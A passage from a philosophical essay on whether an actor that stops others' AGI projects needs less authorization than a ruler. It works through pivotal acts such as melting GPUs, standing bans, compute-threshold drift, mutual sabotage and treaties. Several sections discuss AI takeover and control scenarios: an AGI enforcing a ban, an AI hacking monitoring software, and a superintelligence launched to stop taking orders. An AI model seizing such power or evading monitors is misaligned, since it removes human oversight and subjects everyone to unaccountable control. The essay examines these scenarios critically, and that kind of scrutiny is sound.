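If Wellman is right, a state is in effect carrying out a large, continuous rescue, and step 2 is much less appealing. Simmons replies that this account fails, as does every other attempt to explain a duty to obey the law. Part of his objection is that duties to rescue arise only occasionally, while states rule continuously. If you pull a child out of a pond, you have done your duty once the child is safe, and nobody gains a right to send you back to the pond every week. A state requires taxes and obedience every year, even when nobody needs rescuing.

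Simmons's contrast fits the difference between a strike and a standing ban, but it assumes that the emergency ends. As long as people can make chips and know how to use them, somebody could start another dangerous project. The danger would then be like a permanent undertow at a beach, which requires a lifeguard every day. Swimmers accept the lifeguard, but they expect the town to have appointed them. A lasting danger can justify a permanent rescuer, and it also gives people time to choose who that will be.

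In *Just and Unjust Laws*, a chapter of the same book, Wellman also considers the worry that a duty of rescue can't justify policies that demand extreme sacrifices or save nobody from peril. Giving up one computing cluster for a year might count as an easy rescue, but giving up forty years of the medicines that AGI could have discovered wouldn't, at least for people who need them. The easy-rescue argument for a standing ban therefore gets weaker as the ban goes on, unless the danger it prevents is so great that people have a duty to make even large sacrifices.

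### More power, more authorization

One could let the required standard rise with the power an actor exercises, rather than draw a sharp line between rescuers and rulers. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reason this way about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. Philosophers who write about states usually hold them to a very strong conception of legitimacy, in which a legitimate state can oblige people to obey all its rules, may enforce them by coercion, and may use coercion to keep other actors out of its domain. Buchanan and Keohane consider this too strong for global institutions, which generally don't wield coercive power.

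They therefore think it is unrealistic to ask these institutions to be as democratic as states. They also think the consent of states isn't enough, since many consenting governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. They propose a standard between these two, which includes the requirement that an institution be able to revise its goals in response to outside criticism. They also warn against withholding support until an institution is fully just, because progress toward justice needs institutions that work.

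An actor that stops AGI projects by force qualifies for little of this reduction in the standard. Destroying data centres uses coercion to keep others out of a domain, so Buchanan and Keohane's reason for relaxing the standard doesn't apply. A treaty organization that only inspected sites and published its findings would have a better claim to the middle standard. It would still need more than governments' signatures, but it wouldn't have to wait for a perfectly fair world.

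In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) writes about the power of search engines, social media and language models. He measures one party's power over others by how large and robust its effects are (degree), how much of a person's life they cover (scope), and how many people the party has power over (concentration). A bank that can disable a debtor's car remotely has a greater degree of power than one that has to send debt collectors, even if the debt is the same.

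According to Lazar, any such power raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and a community's right to determine its own affairs, even when its holder uses it well. To answer them fully, the power must be used for a good purpose, through a proper procedure and by an actor with the authority to decide. The more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from them.

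Lazar's example is the system that Google and Apple built in 2020 for tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. A central database would have helped health workers trace infections but exposed everyone's contacts. The companies chose a decentralized design, and so decided for everybody how to weigh privacy against public health. Lazar thinks this decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies got it right. The same objection would apply to a laboratory that destroyed its rivals' chips, even if it was right about the risks.

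Lazar explains in a handout that a worthy enough purpose can override the objections to power even without authority, but the objections still apply. They no longer apply when someone with proper authority uses the power legitimately. He could therefore consistently say that a laboratory ought to strike and that it would still wrong people by deciding for them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that the power is legitimate and in the right hands. A secret strike would fail this requirement even if a government had approved it, because the public would only see the data centres stop working.

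Maring thinks that the quantity of power can't explain what is special about political authority. An elderly shopper who asks you to fetch cereal from a high shelf gives you one reason to act, while a government claims to give you thousands. But how many things a government may direct is a separate question from what entitles it to direct anybody at all. Maring traces the problem to how governments issue demands, which differs from how equals give each other reasons, and concludes that the solution is a genuinely democratic system. If this is right, a ban with a single rule needs the same kind of entitlement as a full government, although it has fewer rules to justify.

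### Five ways to measure power

Even if more power requires more authorization, power can be greater in several ways. An actor can control more of people's lives (scope), decide more by its own judgment (discretion), or make decisions in which people have more to gain or lose (stakes). Its power can also last longer or be harder to reverse.

| | Single strike | Standing ban | World-shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
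| Scope | Low: large AI clusters and whatever depends on them | Moderate: chips, data centres and AI research | Very high: institutions, settlement, ways of life |
| Duration | Hours or days | Decades, perhaps longer | Centuries |
| Discretion | Low to moderate: which machines count as targets | Moderate to high: thresholds, inspections, penalties | Very high |
| Stakes | Very high: extinction, or a war | Very high: the same, plus decades of lost benefits | Very high |
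| Reversibility | Mixed: owners can replace chips, but nobody can revive the dead | Mixed: the enforcer can lift the ban, but people can't recover the lost years | Low |

World-shaping scores at least as high as the others on every measure of power and is the hardest to undo, so step 2 holds if "ruling" means world-shaping. It is harder to compare a strike with a ban. The strike is narrow and brief, but it could save or kill hundreds of millions of people, and everyday practice suggests that the stakes matter a lot in deciding how much authorization is needed. For example, a surgeon needs the patient's signature to work on one organ for an hour, while a town council makes decisions about parking and rubbish for decades and few residents ask for a referendum on each one.

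Surgeons may operate without consent on a patient who is unconscious and dying because nobody can ask the patient in time, however large or small the operation. The same reason excuses a passer-by who takes a drunk person's keys. The time available to ask is also a better reason than scope to require more authorization for a standing ban. There may be no way to ask anyone during the first hour of an emergency, but there are plenty of opportunities during a ban that lasts forty years.

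### Twenty interventions instead of one

To illustrate the effect of duration, suppose that an actor has to intervene every two years for forty years, and that each intervention carries a 2% chance of starting a war. The chance of getting through all twenty interventions without a war is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of war. Someone who accepted the 2% risk of a single intervention hasn't thereby accepted the risk of the whole series.

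Suppose the earlier project has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, and a war would kill one billion. A single round that ended the danger for good would save 800 million lives in expectation and kill 20 million people, a ratio of 40 to 1. If ending the same danger takes twenty rounds, expected deaths from war rise to about 330 million and the ratio falls to about 2.4 to 1, which fails the standard of saving at least five people for every innocent person killed. Eight rounds is the most that would meet this standard. An enforcer who judges each round separately could easily miss this, because they would count the same 800 million lives as saved in every round.

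The result is different if the danger recurs. Suppose that without intervention a new project would begin every two years, each with its own 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within forty years would be about 88%. Preventing the whole series would save about seven billion lives in expectation, roughly 21 for each life lost in the war, so it would pass easily.

A long campaign may therefore be justified, but showing that would require assessing the whole campaign. Whoever authorizes the first round should know whether they are agreeing to only that round or a longer campaign.

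### Kant's objection to private enforcement

Stopping others from building dangerous AGI needs less authorization than ruling only if rescuing people requires less than ruling them. Immanuel Kant's political philosophy narrows that difference by requiring more of the rescuer. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant held that everyone has a right to be independent of other people's choices, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Without a common authority, each person acts on their own judgment of what is right, and even honest people disagree about where one person's rights end and another's begin. When one of them enforces a private judgment, the others become subject to that person's will. Arthur Ripstein, who reconstructs Kant's argument in *Force and Freedom* (2009), stresses that good judgment doesn't solve this problem, because the objection is to one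 private person settling the matter for another, even if they settle it well.

An impartial and extremely well-informed AI could in principle remove Locke's worry about people judging their own cases. It wouldn't remove Kant's worry, because people would still be subject to the will of whoever decided to deploy it.

The objection is more persuasive for some rights than for others. Massimo Renzo defends a similar view in *Natural Duties and Political Authority*, another post in the blog's discussion of Huemer's book. People can know that torturing innocent people is wrong without a legislature, but a natural right to property doesn't settle which rules of taxation or inheritance a society should have. Renzo thinks that in some cases there is no right answer until an authority chooses one.

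The right not to be endangered by AGI may cover both cases where people already share a rule and cases where someone has to make one. Most people would say that nobody may impose a 10% risk of death on the whole world for profit, even without a law against it. But reasonable people could either permit or forbid a one-in-a-million risk from a project that might cure several diseases, just as they could choose different rules of inheritance. Somewhere between these two risks, a private enforcer would be making a rule rather than applying one that everyone already has.

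When there is no common authority and no time to create one, Kant's view seems to leave people with no rightful way to protect themselves. Kant answered that people may force one another to leave the state of nature and accept a shared system of law. Applied to AGI, this would permit pressure on a government to join a treaty more readily than it would permit a laboratory to destroy the government's chips. That ordering is nearly the reverse of the claim that stopping others needs less authorization than ruling.

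### Renzo's argument that rule is self-defence

In *State Legitimacy and Self-Defence*, Renzo (2011) narrows the gap by arguing that rulers need less authorization. Renzo imagines twenty people in a lifeboat who will starve unless all of them row to land. Fifteen want to organize the rowing, but the other five refuse because they wrongly believe the current will carry the boat ashore in time. Without the five, the boat would be light enough for the fifteen to row, so the five are a threat to them. Renzo concludes that the fifteen may, in self-defence, force the five to join.

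Joining the scheme involves more than rowing, because somebody has to choose the course, the technique and the rest breaks. Once the five have joined, the scheme's instructions give them new duties. Renzo argues that people who refuse to enter a reasonably just state endanger their neighbours in the same way, because they prevent it from providing order and security. He relies only on a duty not to threaten others with harm, which even libertarians accept. The argument assumes that only a state can provide the rule of law and a minimally secure life, and by itself it justifies only a rather minimal state.

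The five passengers are a lot like AGI developers who sincerely believe their project is safe. If Renzo is right, the people these developers endanger could not only stop them but also put them under a standing system of rules, on the same grounds that would justify a strike.

Uwe Steinhoff, in *On Renzo’s Attempt to Ground State Legitimacy in a Right to Self-Defense*, replies that refusing to be subject to a state is no threat at all, so forcing people into one can't be self-defence. This seems true of a country that has no large data centres and won't sign an AGI treaty, because it hasn't endangered anyone. Other countries could act if it began training an AGI, but they would need some other reason to impose inspectors on it beforehand. Renzo could answer that the country gives AGI developers somewhere to move to. This answer is weaker if other countries would have months to notice a new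 data centre, because they could wait. It is stronger if they couldn't detect one in time without inspectors, because refusing inspection then starts to look like a threat.

Renzo also denies that a ruler must claim authority over everything in order to claim any. In his reply to Huemer, Bob is in charge of getting a lifeboat to shore. If Bob orders the passengers to dance for him, they can ignore him, just as you can ignore a boss who tells you whom to date. But if he picks a route that turns out to be longer than necessary, they should still row it, because no leader is infallible and a crew that rows in several directions gets nowhere. Bob's authority is therefore content-independent within a narrow task, which is what the enforcer of a compute threshold would need. In his book, Huemer argues against this kind of leeway, pointing out that we expect corporations to do wrong occasionally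 but don't conclude that they have a right to.

In the story, some of the passengers picked Bob. Self-defence may explain why the five have to join a rowing scheme, but it doesn't explain why Bob should lead it if someone else could lead it equally well. With AGI, several governments and companies might each offer to lead. Even if Renzo is right that preventing harm can justify a ruler, people would still need a way to choose among the candidates.

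### Having the power without using it

A laboratory that could stop every AGI project could do many other things too. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to release tiny machines that melt every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He considers this unrealistic and uses it only as an illustration. Machines that could find every GPU cluster on Earth could also find every tank, and Yudkowsky has remarked that if an AI could melt the GPUs safely, telling the machines to melt other things, or demonstrating a credible threat to do so, probably wouldn't be much harder.

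Lazar mentions a "republican" idea of freedom, which he credits to the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. If this is right, everyone on Earth would lose some freedom as soon as the laboratory had its machines, even before it used them. Lazar asks the people who build AI whether they should have such power in the first place. If the authorization an actor needs depends on the power it has, a laboratory that intends one strike needs as much as one that intends to rule, and the claim that stopping others needs less authorization than ruling fails.

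Requiring a mandate from anyone with the power to harm others would be absurd in ordinary life. A passer-by who takes a drunk driver's keys could steal the car, and a heavyweight boxer who walks into a bar could terrorize the customers. Neither needs a mandate, because the police can deal with a thief or a violent boxer. Republican theorists object to power that nobody else can check, and a laboratory that could disable any opponent's weapons would have that kind of power.

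The standard also applies to the projects the laboratory wants to stop, because a rival that built a safe AGI first would gain the same unchecked power. The laboratory could fairly point out that nobody had authorized its rival either, but that wouldn't authorize the laboratory.

The gap between the two standards depends on what happens after the strike. If the machines fell apart after melting the GPUs, and the laboratory then destroyed the AGI that designed them, the laboratory would have held its power for only a few days. If it kept the AGI in case somebody rebuilt the GPUs, it would have power over everyone for as long as it did so, even if it never used the AGI again.

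## What keeping AGI from being built requires

Step 3 of the argument holds that an actor can stop others' dangerous AGI projects without ruling anyone. A single strike fits that description, provided the projects stay stopped afterwards. But if a laboratory melted every large GPU cluster on Earth and then destroyed its own AGI, the factories that made the GPUs would still be standing, and thousands of engineers would still know how to use new ones.

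### Melting the GPUs once

In one forum discussion, a reader described the standard example of a pivotal act as melting all the GPUs in the world and then shutting down. The reader liked it because an AI with one limited task ought to be easier to build than one with open-ended goals. Somebody replied that this wouldn't count, because people would build more GPUs. The system would have to keep melting them until the world reached a better situation. It would also have to deal with everyone who wanted their GPUs back, so either governments would have to accept the plan or the system would have to be very hard to stop. Somebody would eventually need to switch it off, since a world that could never build a safe AGI would lose most of what the future could offer.

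Yudkowsky similarly said that nanomachines would count as a pivotal act if they melted all the GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas melting the GPUs once would only cause a costly delay. An unlock implies that somebody can lift the suspension. Until they do, they decide whether anyone on Earth may connect two GPUs, a power that is hard to reconcile with a claim not to govern.

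One sceptic concluded that any real pivotal act would require the AI team to become a world government with an AGI behind it. Another reader suggested exceptions: an AGI might use propaganda to persuade people to stop building AGI, or release nanomachines that do little except destroy GPUs and are extremely hard to eradicate. The sceptic thought that propaganda on that scale amounted to world government, and expected people to find ways around the nanomachines' definition of a GPU.

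The definition is a serious problem because ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and projects can spread a computation over many small machines. Chip designers could also study which features the nanomachines detect and build an AI chip without them. A defender of the idea answered that anyone with such nanomachines could make further moves as needed. That is probably true, but each move would be a new decision about what people may own. Somebody would have to notice the disguised chip, judge whether its buyers wanted it for AI or for video games, and rewrite the definition, much as legislatures do when chemists slightly alter a banned drug.

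The team would also have to hold off governments. One reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team right after the strike, confiscate its AGI and put it to other uses. Yudkowsky agreed that no big laboratory's owners or host government would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine a laboratory making an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted that a small state could withstand the pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. So the prevention can last only if major governments support it or the laboratory can defeat them. A laboratory that can defeat them has supremacy, which Huemer counts as one of the features of a ruler's authority.

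The team would need to continuously enforce one prohibition everywhere and keep adjusting it. Calling this "world government" is still an exaggeration, because the team wouldn't need to run schools or settle divorces.

### Critch's immune system

In June 2022, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gave an example of prevention that no single actor would carry out. In this "AI immune system", the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a distributed network of electromagnetic emitters then shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each contributed a part, which would be safer because the change would come piecemeal. Critch assumed for the sake of argument that the finished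 system would be enough.

Yudkowsky replied under the post, asking Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether anyone could be sure the dictatorship would stay friendly to its own citizens. He explained that he had talked about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and he thought Critch's version sounded milder mainly because it was vaguer.

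What Critch described doesn't imply a dictatorship. Many states apply shared safety rules to airliners, each on its own territory, without one ruler over them all. But a state that ignores those rules mostly endangers the people on its own aircraft, whereas a state that refuses the emitters could host the AGI that kills everyone. The network must therefore either cover unwilling countries or leave a gap in coverage. One commenter asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a supposed rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often the system would be wrong. Another argued that rogue AI is so hard to recognize that complicated software would have to do most of the monitoring, and that a capable AI could probably hack that software.

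Under Critch's proposal, dozens of governments would each agree to their own part, which would give them a much stronger claim to authorization than one company with a secret plan. Together, though, the governments would have about as much power over the world's computers as Yudkowsky's imagined dictatorship, and they would need it for as long as people could build rogue AI.

### How a compute threshold drifts

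A ban needs a limit that inspectors can check. The usual candidate is a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation above which training an AI model is restricted. This is fairly easy to police while a dangerous model takes a building full of chips to train. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If training efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, a capability that takes T₀ operations today will take, after *t* years,

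T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

Suppose that training an AGI would take 10²⁵ operations now, although nobody knows the real number, and that *g* is 3. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, could finish in about 29 days if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. After ten years the requirement would be 59,049 times smaller, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. One accelerator could then finish the training in roughly five days, even if chips hadn't improved. An enforcer that began by watching very large data centres would by then have to watch anyone who had one of these chips.

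The enforcer could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but it would need to know *g*. Suppose the threshold starts at the danger point and the enforcer lowers it threefold each year, while efficiency improves tenfold. After three years, the threshold is 27 times lower, but the computation an AGI needs is 1,000 times lower, so anyone could legally use 37 times as much as an AGI needs. To avoid this mistake, somebody would have to keep estimating *g*, probably with access to laboratories' unpublished research, and everyone else would have to obey the estimate even if they had a better one. This obedience is again content-independent, and it becomes more demanding with time.

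### How fast efficiency is improving

The figure of 3 comes from older estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, in which algorithmic efficiency improves roughly three- to fourfold a year, halving the computation needed for a given result every six to eight months.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and modeled it as C = k log F + b, where F is the number of training operations, k is how much extra computation raises the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at different sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell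 by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Because k varied so much between families, the estimate ranged from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

The study's first author, Anson Ho, later surveyed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, including the training that follows pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. Ho added that this answer might change from day to day. It is probably the best single figure available, and it shortens the earlier timetable considerably. An AGI that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would come within reach of one accelerator in under five years. By the same formula, one accelerator could train it in 2.5 seconds after ten years, which is a good reason not to extend a rate measured over a few years across a decade.

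MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher range, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on its LessWrong copy thought this was too high but threefold was too low. The paper measures how quickly developers can match, with less compute, a capability that somebody has already reached. Part of that speed comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

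Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so would-be builders can't use it to copy an AGI until someone has built one. If the laboratory that melted the GPUs has kept its own AGI, anyone who stole the model or collected enough of its outputs might reproduce it much more cheaply. The laboratory would then have to guard its AGI as closely as it watched everyone else's chips.

### The break in OpenAI's data

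In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

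This doesn't give a value for *g*, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more computation. If only efficiency changed, and loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of efficiency, the new *g* would be the old one raised to the seventh power, not multiplied by seven. For an old *g* of 3, that is more than 2,000-fold a year.

Something else probably contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It may then have fixed the problem and, within a few months, applied two years of accumulated research and used much more computation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested its models on only a small amount of text.

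If gw is right, the break is weak evidence of how fast a threshold would drift under a ban, because a ban would rule out the larger training runs. Drift would be more worrying if AI systems were doing the research. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A ban on large training runs would leave existing models running, and they could keep looking for ways to make small runs more powerful.

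### How far a ban might slow the drift

A ban might slow the drift because some discoveries help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might make a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. An AGI project that had to stay small would gain little from such a design.

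*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers experimental evidence that limits on computation, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models to measure how much computation each one saved, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at that size, even with generous allowances for what they hadn't tested. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the move to transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with scale. Researchers who can't do large runs may also fail to discover which ideas work at scale. The weakness, as Epoch AI observes, is that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations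 and the conclusions extend to 10²³.

Small training runs are a better guide to how quickly training efficiency would improve under a ban than the records of leading laboratories. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. At that size, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the rate at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

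The table shows how many years it would take, at each rate, for the compute needed for the imagined AGI to fall from 10,000 accelerators running for 29 days to one accelerator running for five days.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Basis | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, fixed data and size | 23 |
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, small runs | 17 |
| 3 | Older estimates | 10 |
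| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 5 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast for catching up | 4 |

Enforcement would still be hard at the slower rates. If the computation needed to train the AGI fell 1.9-fold a year, it would be about 1.8 × 10²² operations after ten years, which eighteen accelerators could do in a month. An enforcer that started by looking for clusters of 10,000 chips would then have to find clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

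The slower rates may also be too low, since they come from a period when most ambitious researchers were working on large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model in which capabilities stop improving some time after computation stops growing. But it adds that researchers under a long-term constraint might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as some academics already do. Epoch AI also reported that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training computation. A ban would give thousands of talented people a reason to specialise in the kind of efficiency that defeats it.

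#### Limiting loss instead

One way to stop the drift would be to limit what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss still applies if somebody finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model.

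Loss is an incomplete measure because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a generally friendly reply to Pachocki. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that laboratories under a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods.

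A limit on loss would also take more authority to enforce. Inspectors can count chips without examining any models, but they need to test the model itself to measure loss, and test what it can do to catch gains from reinforcement learning. Developers would have to let outsiders examine their most valuable property before anyone had shown that it was dangerous.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

States might keep AGI from being built without creating any common authority. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each major power would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that came close to superintelligence. If the threats were credible, nobody would need to carry them out. In his review of the proposal, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz distinguishes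 the prediction that states will end up in a crude version of this standoff by default from the recommendation that they design a more stable one. The more stable version would have clear distinctions between acceptable and destabilizing projects, agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and AI-assisted inspections.

Having states deter one another from building superintelligence would appeal to anyone worried about world government, because each state would act in its own defence and none would command the others. Locke thought independent states were already in that position. But according to Mowshowitz, deterrence works only if every state believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and will escalate to stop it from being built, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. Governments have often failed to act on much clearer threats, and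 North Korea correctly bet that nobody would do enough to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is harder to recognize than a bomb. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage can stop a large project for long, and isn't sure what a few months' delay would be worth.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) also point out that projects need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival states can't see what they are doing and interfere. They rate the danger of war under this system as high and note that its stability depends on how visible projects are. Today, leading projects need many thousands of advanced chips in one place. If the threshold falls as the arithmetic suggests, rivals will have fewer obvious buildings to watch, and each state will have more reason to suspect that another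 is hiding something.

The system also involves more governing than the comparison with nuclear weapons implies. Deterring other governments doesn't stop a private group with stolen software, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to control AI chips much as they control the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. They suggest tracking where chips are and protecting model files from theft. States would have to impose these controls on their own companies and residents. Smaller countries would live, without having been consulted, under limits that the great powers had set by threatening each other.

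### A treaty to halt development

Barnett and Scher prefer an international agreement. They want governments to build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if governments choose to. This would prepare for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that would last until the field had justified confidence that it could resume without catastrophe, which they warn might take decades of research. They rate the resulting risks of war and loss of control as low, and the risk that the world gets stuck with harmful institutions or values as moderate. They admit that a Halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI.

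In November 2025, MIRI followed this with a draft international agreement that combines compute thresholds, chip registration, inspection, limits on research, and enforcement. A threshold is useless unless inspectors know where the chips are, so chips have to be registered. Inspectors also need access to data centres and some way to check the work done there, because a chip's location doesn't reveal what its owner is computing. As efficiency improves, they need this access to smaller and smaller sites. A registry of large clusters would mostly list companies and government agencies, but one that covered single accelerators would also list universities, film studios and hobbyists.

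Limits on research are different because they slow the drift itself. If *g* stayed at 3, the smallest dangerous cluster that inspectors would have to find would become about 59,000 times smaller in ten years. If research limits brought *g* down to 1.2, it would become only about six times smaller. A research ban could therefore spare many people from having their computers inspected, but it would forbid mathematicians and computer scientists to investigate certain questions, and perhaps to publish certain results. That is a serious power even for a democratic government, and it isn't comparable to stopping a drunk driver.

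Enforcement against countries that signed can rest on their consent. Countries that didn't sign raise the same problem as Renzo's lifeboat, and the drift makes it worse, because a country with no large clusters could eventually start a dangerous project with equipment that satellites can't see. The parties would then have to choose between inspecting a country that never agreed to inspections and accepting a gap in the ban.

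The table compares who would hold each power under the two systems.

| Power | Mutual sabotage | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is too dangerous | Each major power, about its rivals | The parties together, with regular revisions |
| Finding violations | Intelligence services, perhaps with agreed inspections | Inspectors with a right of entry |
| Tracking chips | Each state, at home and through export controls | A shared register |
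| Controlling knowledge | States protect models and research secrets from theft | Law forbids some research |
| Using force | Any power that feels threatened | Parties punish cheating and decide what to do about outsiders |
| Ending the restrictions | Nobody in particular | The parties, when they judge AI safe to resume |

An agreement involves more formal authority than mutual sabotage, but it also gives people somebody to complain to. Under mutual sabotage, a company whose data centre burned down might never learn who decided its project was too dangerous, or why. Both are ongoing systems of enforcement, and according to these accounts either could last for decades.

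### When a short intervention could be enough

The best case for step 3, even granting all of this, is that somebody else can do the maintenance. A driver who comes across a crash may stand in the road and direct traffic until the police arrive. Nobody appointed the driver, but people accept it because it will be over in twenty minutes. Similarly, a laboratory could melt the GPUs to hold off dangerous AGI until governments agree on a treaty or somebody builds a safe one. The laboratory would then need authorization only for that interval, and whoever took over would need their own.

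How long the interval can last depends on how quickly the danger returns. Suppose a rival was about to train an AGI when the strike destroyed its cluster, and that it needs five years to replace the chips at a steady pace. It can start the same training run sooner than that, because the computation the run needs falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the rival has *t*/5 of its old cluster and needs 1/gᵗ of the old computation, so it can start when the two are equal. If *g* is 3, the strike delays the run by about 15 months. If *g* is 10, the delay is under ten months. Even at 1.9, the slower rate that seems more likely when chips are scarce, it is only about 20 months.

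New START took about a year to negotiate, from spring 2009 to April 2010, but it had only two parties. The Biological Weapons Convention took nearly four years. An AGI treaty would need many parties and would have to be negotiated about as quickly as New START, or the laboratory would have to strike again. Governments can move quickly in an emergency, and seeing every GPU cluster melt would convince many of them that AI is powerful. It might also convince them that the laboratory was the main danger. A government that has just lost billions of dollars' worth of computers may not want to sign a treaty recommended by the people who destroyed them. The period after the strike is more likely to end well if the treaty is mostly written beforehand and several governments already support it, but in that case the laboratory would also have had time to ask those governments about the strike.

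*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong essay, describes a more hopeful handover. Its author expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' instructions. If AI progress is fairly gradual, these AGIs won't be able to melt GPUs with nanomachines, so their owners would have to sabotage rival projects by more conventional means, "followed by elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones". The author hopes that the owners will recognize the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium, while sharing the benefits of their AGI widely enough that other governments accept the moratorium. The owners would use the AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible.

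This is a plausible way to get a short moratorium, and unlike a strike alone, the promise of shared benefits gives other countries a reason to agree. It still includes the monitoring, so while it lasted, the owners would govern what everyone else may build. The author also worries that ethical people would hesitate to use such power and that somebody worse would act first.

In the author's plan, the moratorium ends when the owners have used their AGI to work out how to give an AI good values. They then launch a superintelligence that acts on those values and no longer takes orders. Nobody would have to inspect data centres after that, but the owners would have chosen what governs the future, so they would need the authorization that world-shaping requires.

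## Proposed AI guardians that would only prevent

An AI guardian would prevent one kind of disaster, such as somebody building a dangerous superintelligence, and leave all other decisions to people. This is a much smaller role than that of a superintelligence launched to no longer take orders, which is an example of what critics call AI handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then have the final say over the future of the species.

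A guardian like this might rescue step 3 of the argument, the claim that an actor can stop others' AGI projects without ruling anyone. A ban on AGI seems to need ongoing enforcement, and human enforcers can use their powers for other purposes. If an AI could enforce the ban but could do nothing else, perhaps nobody would be ruling.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

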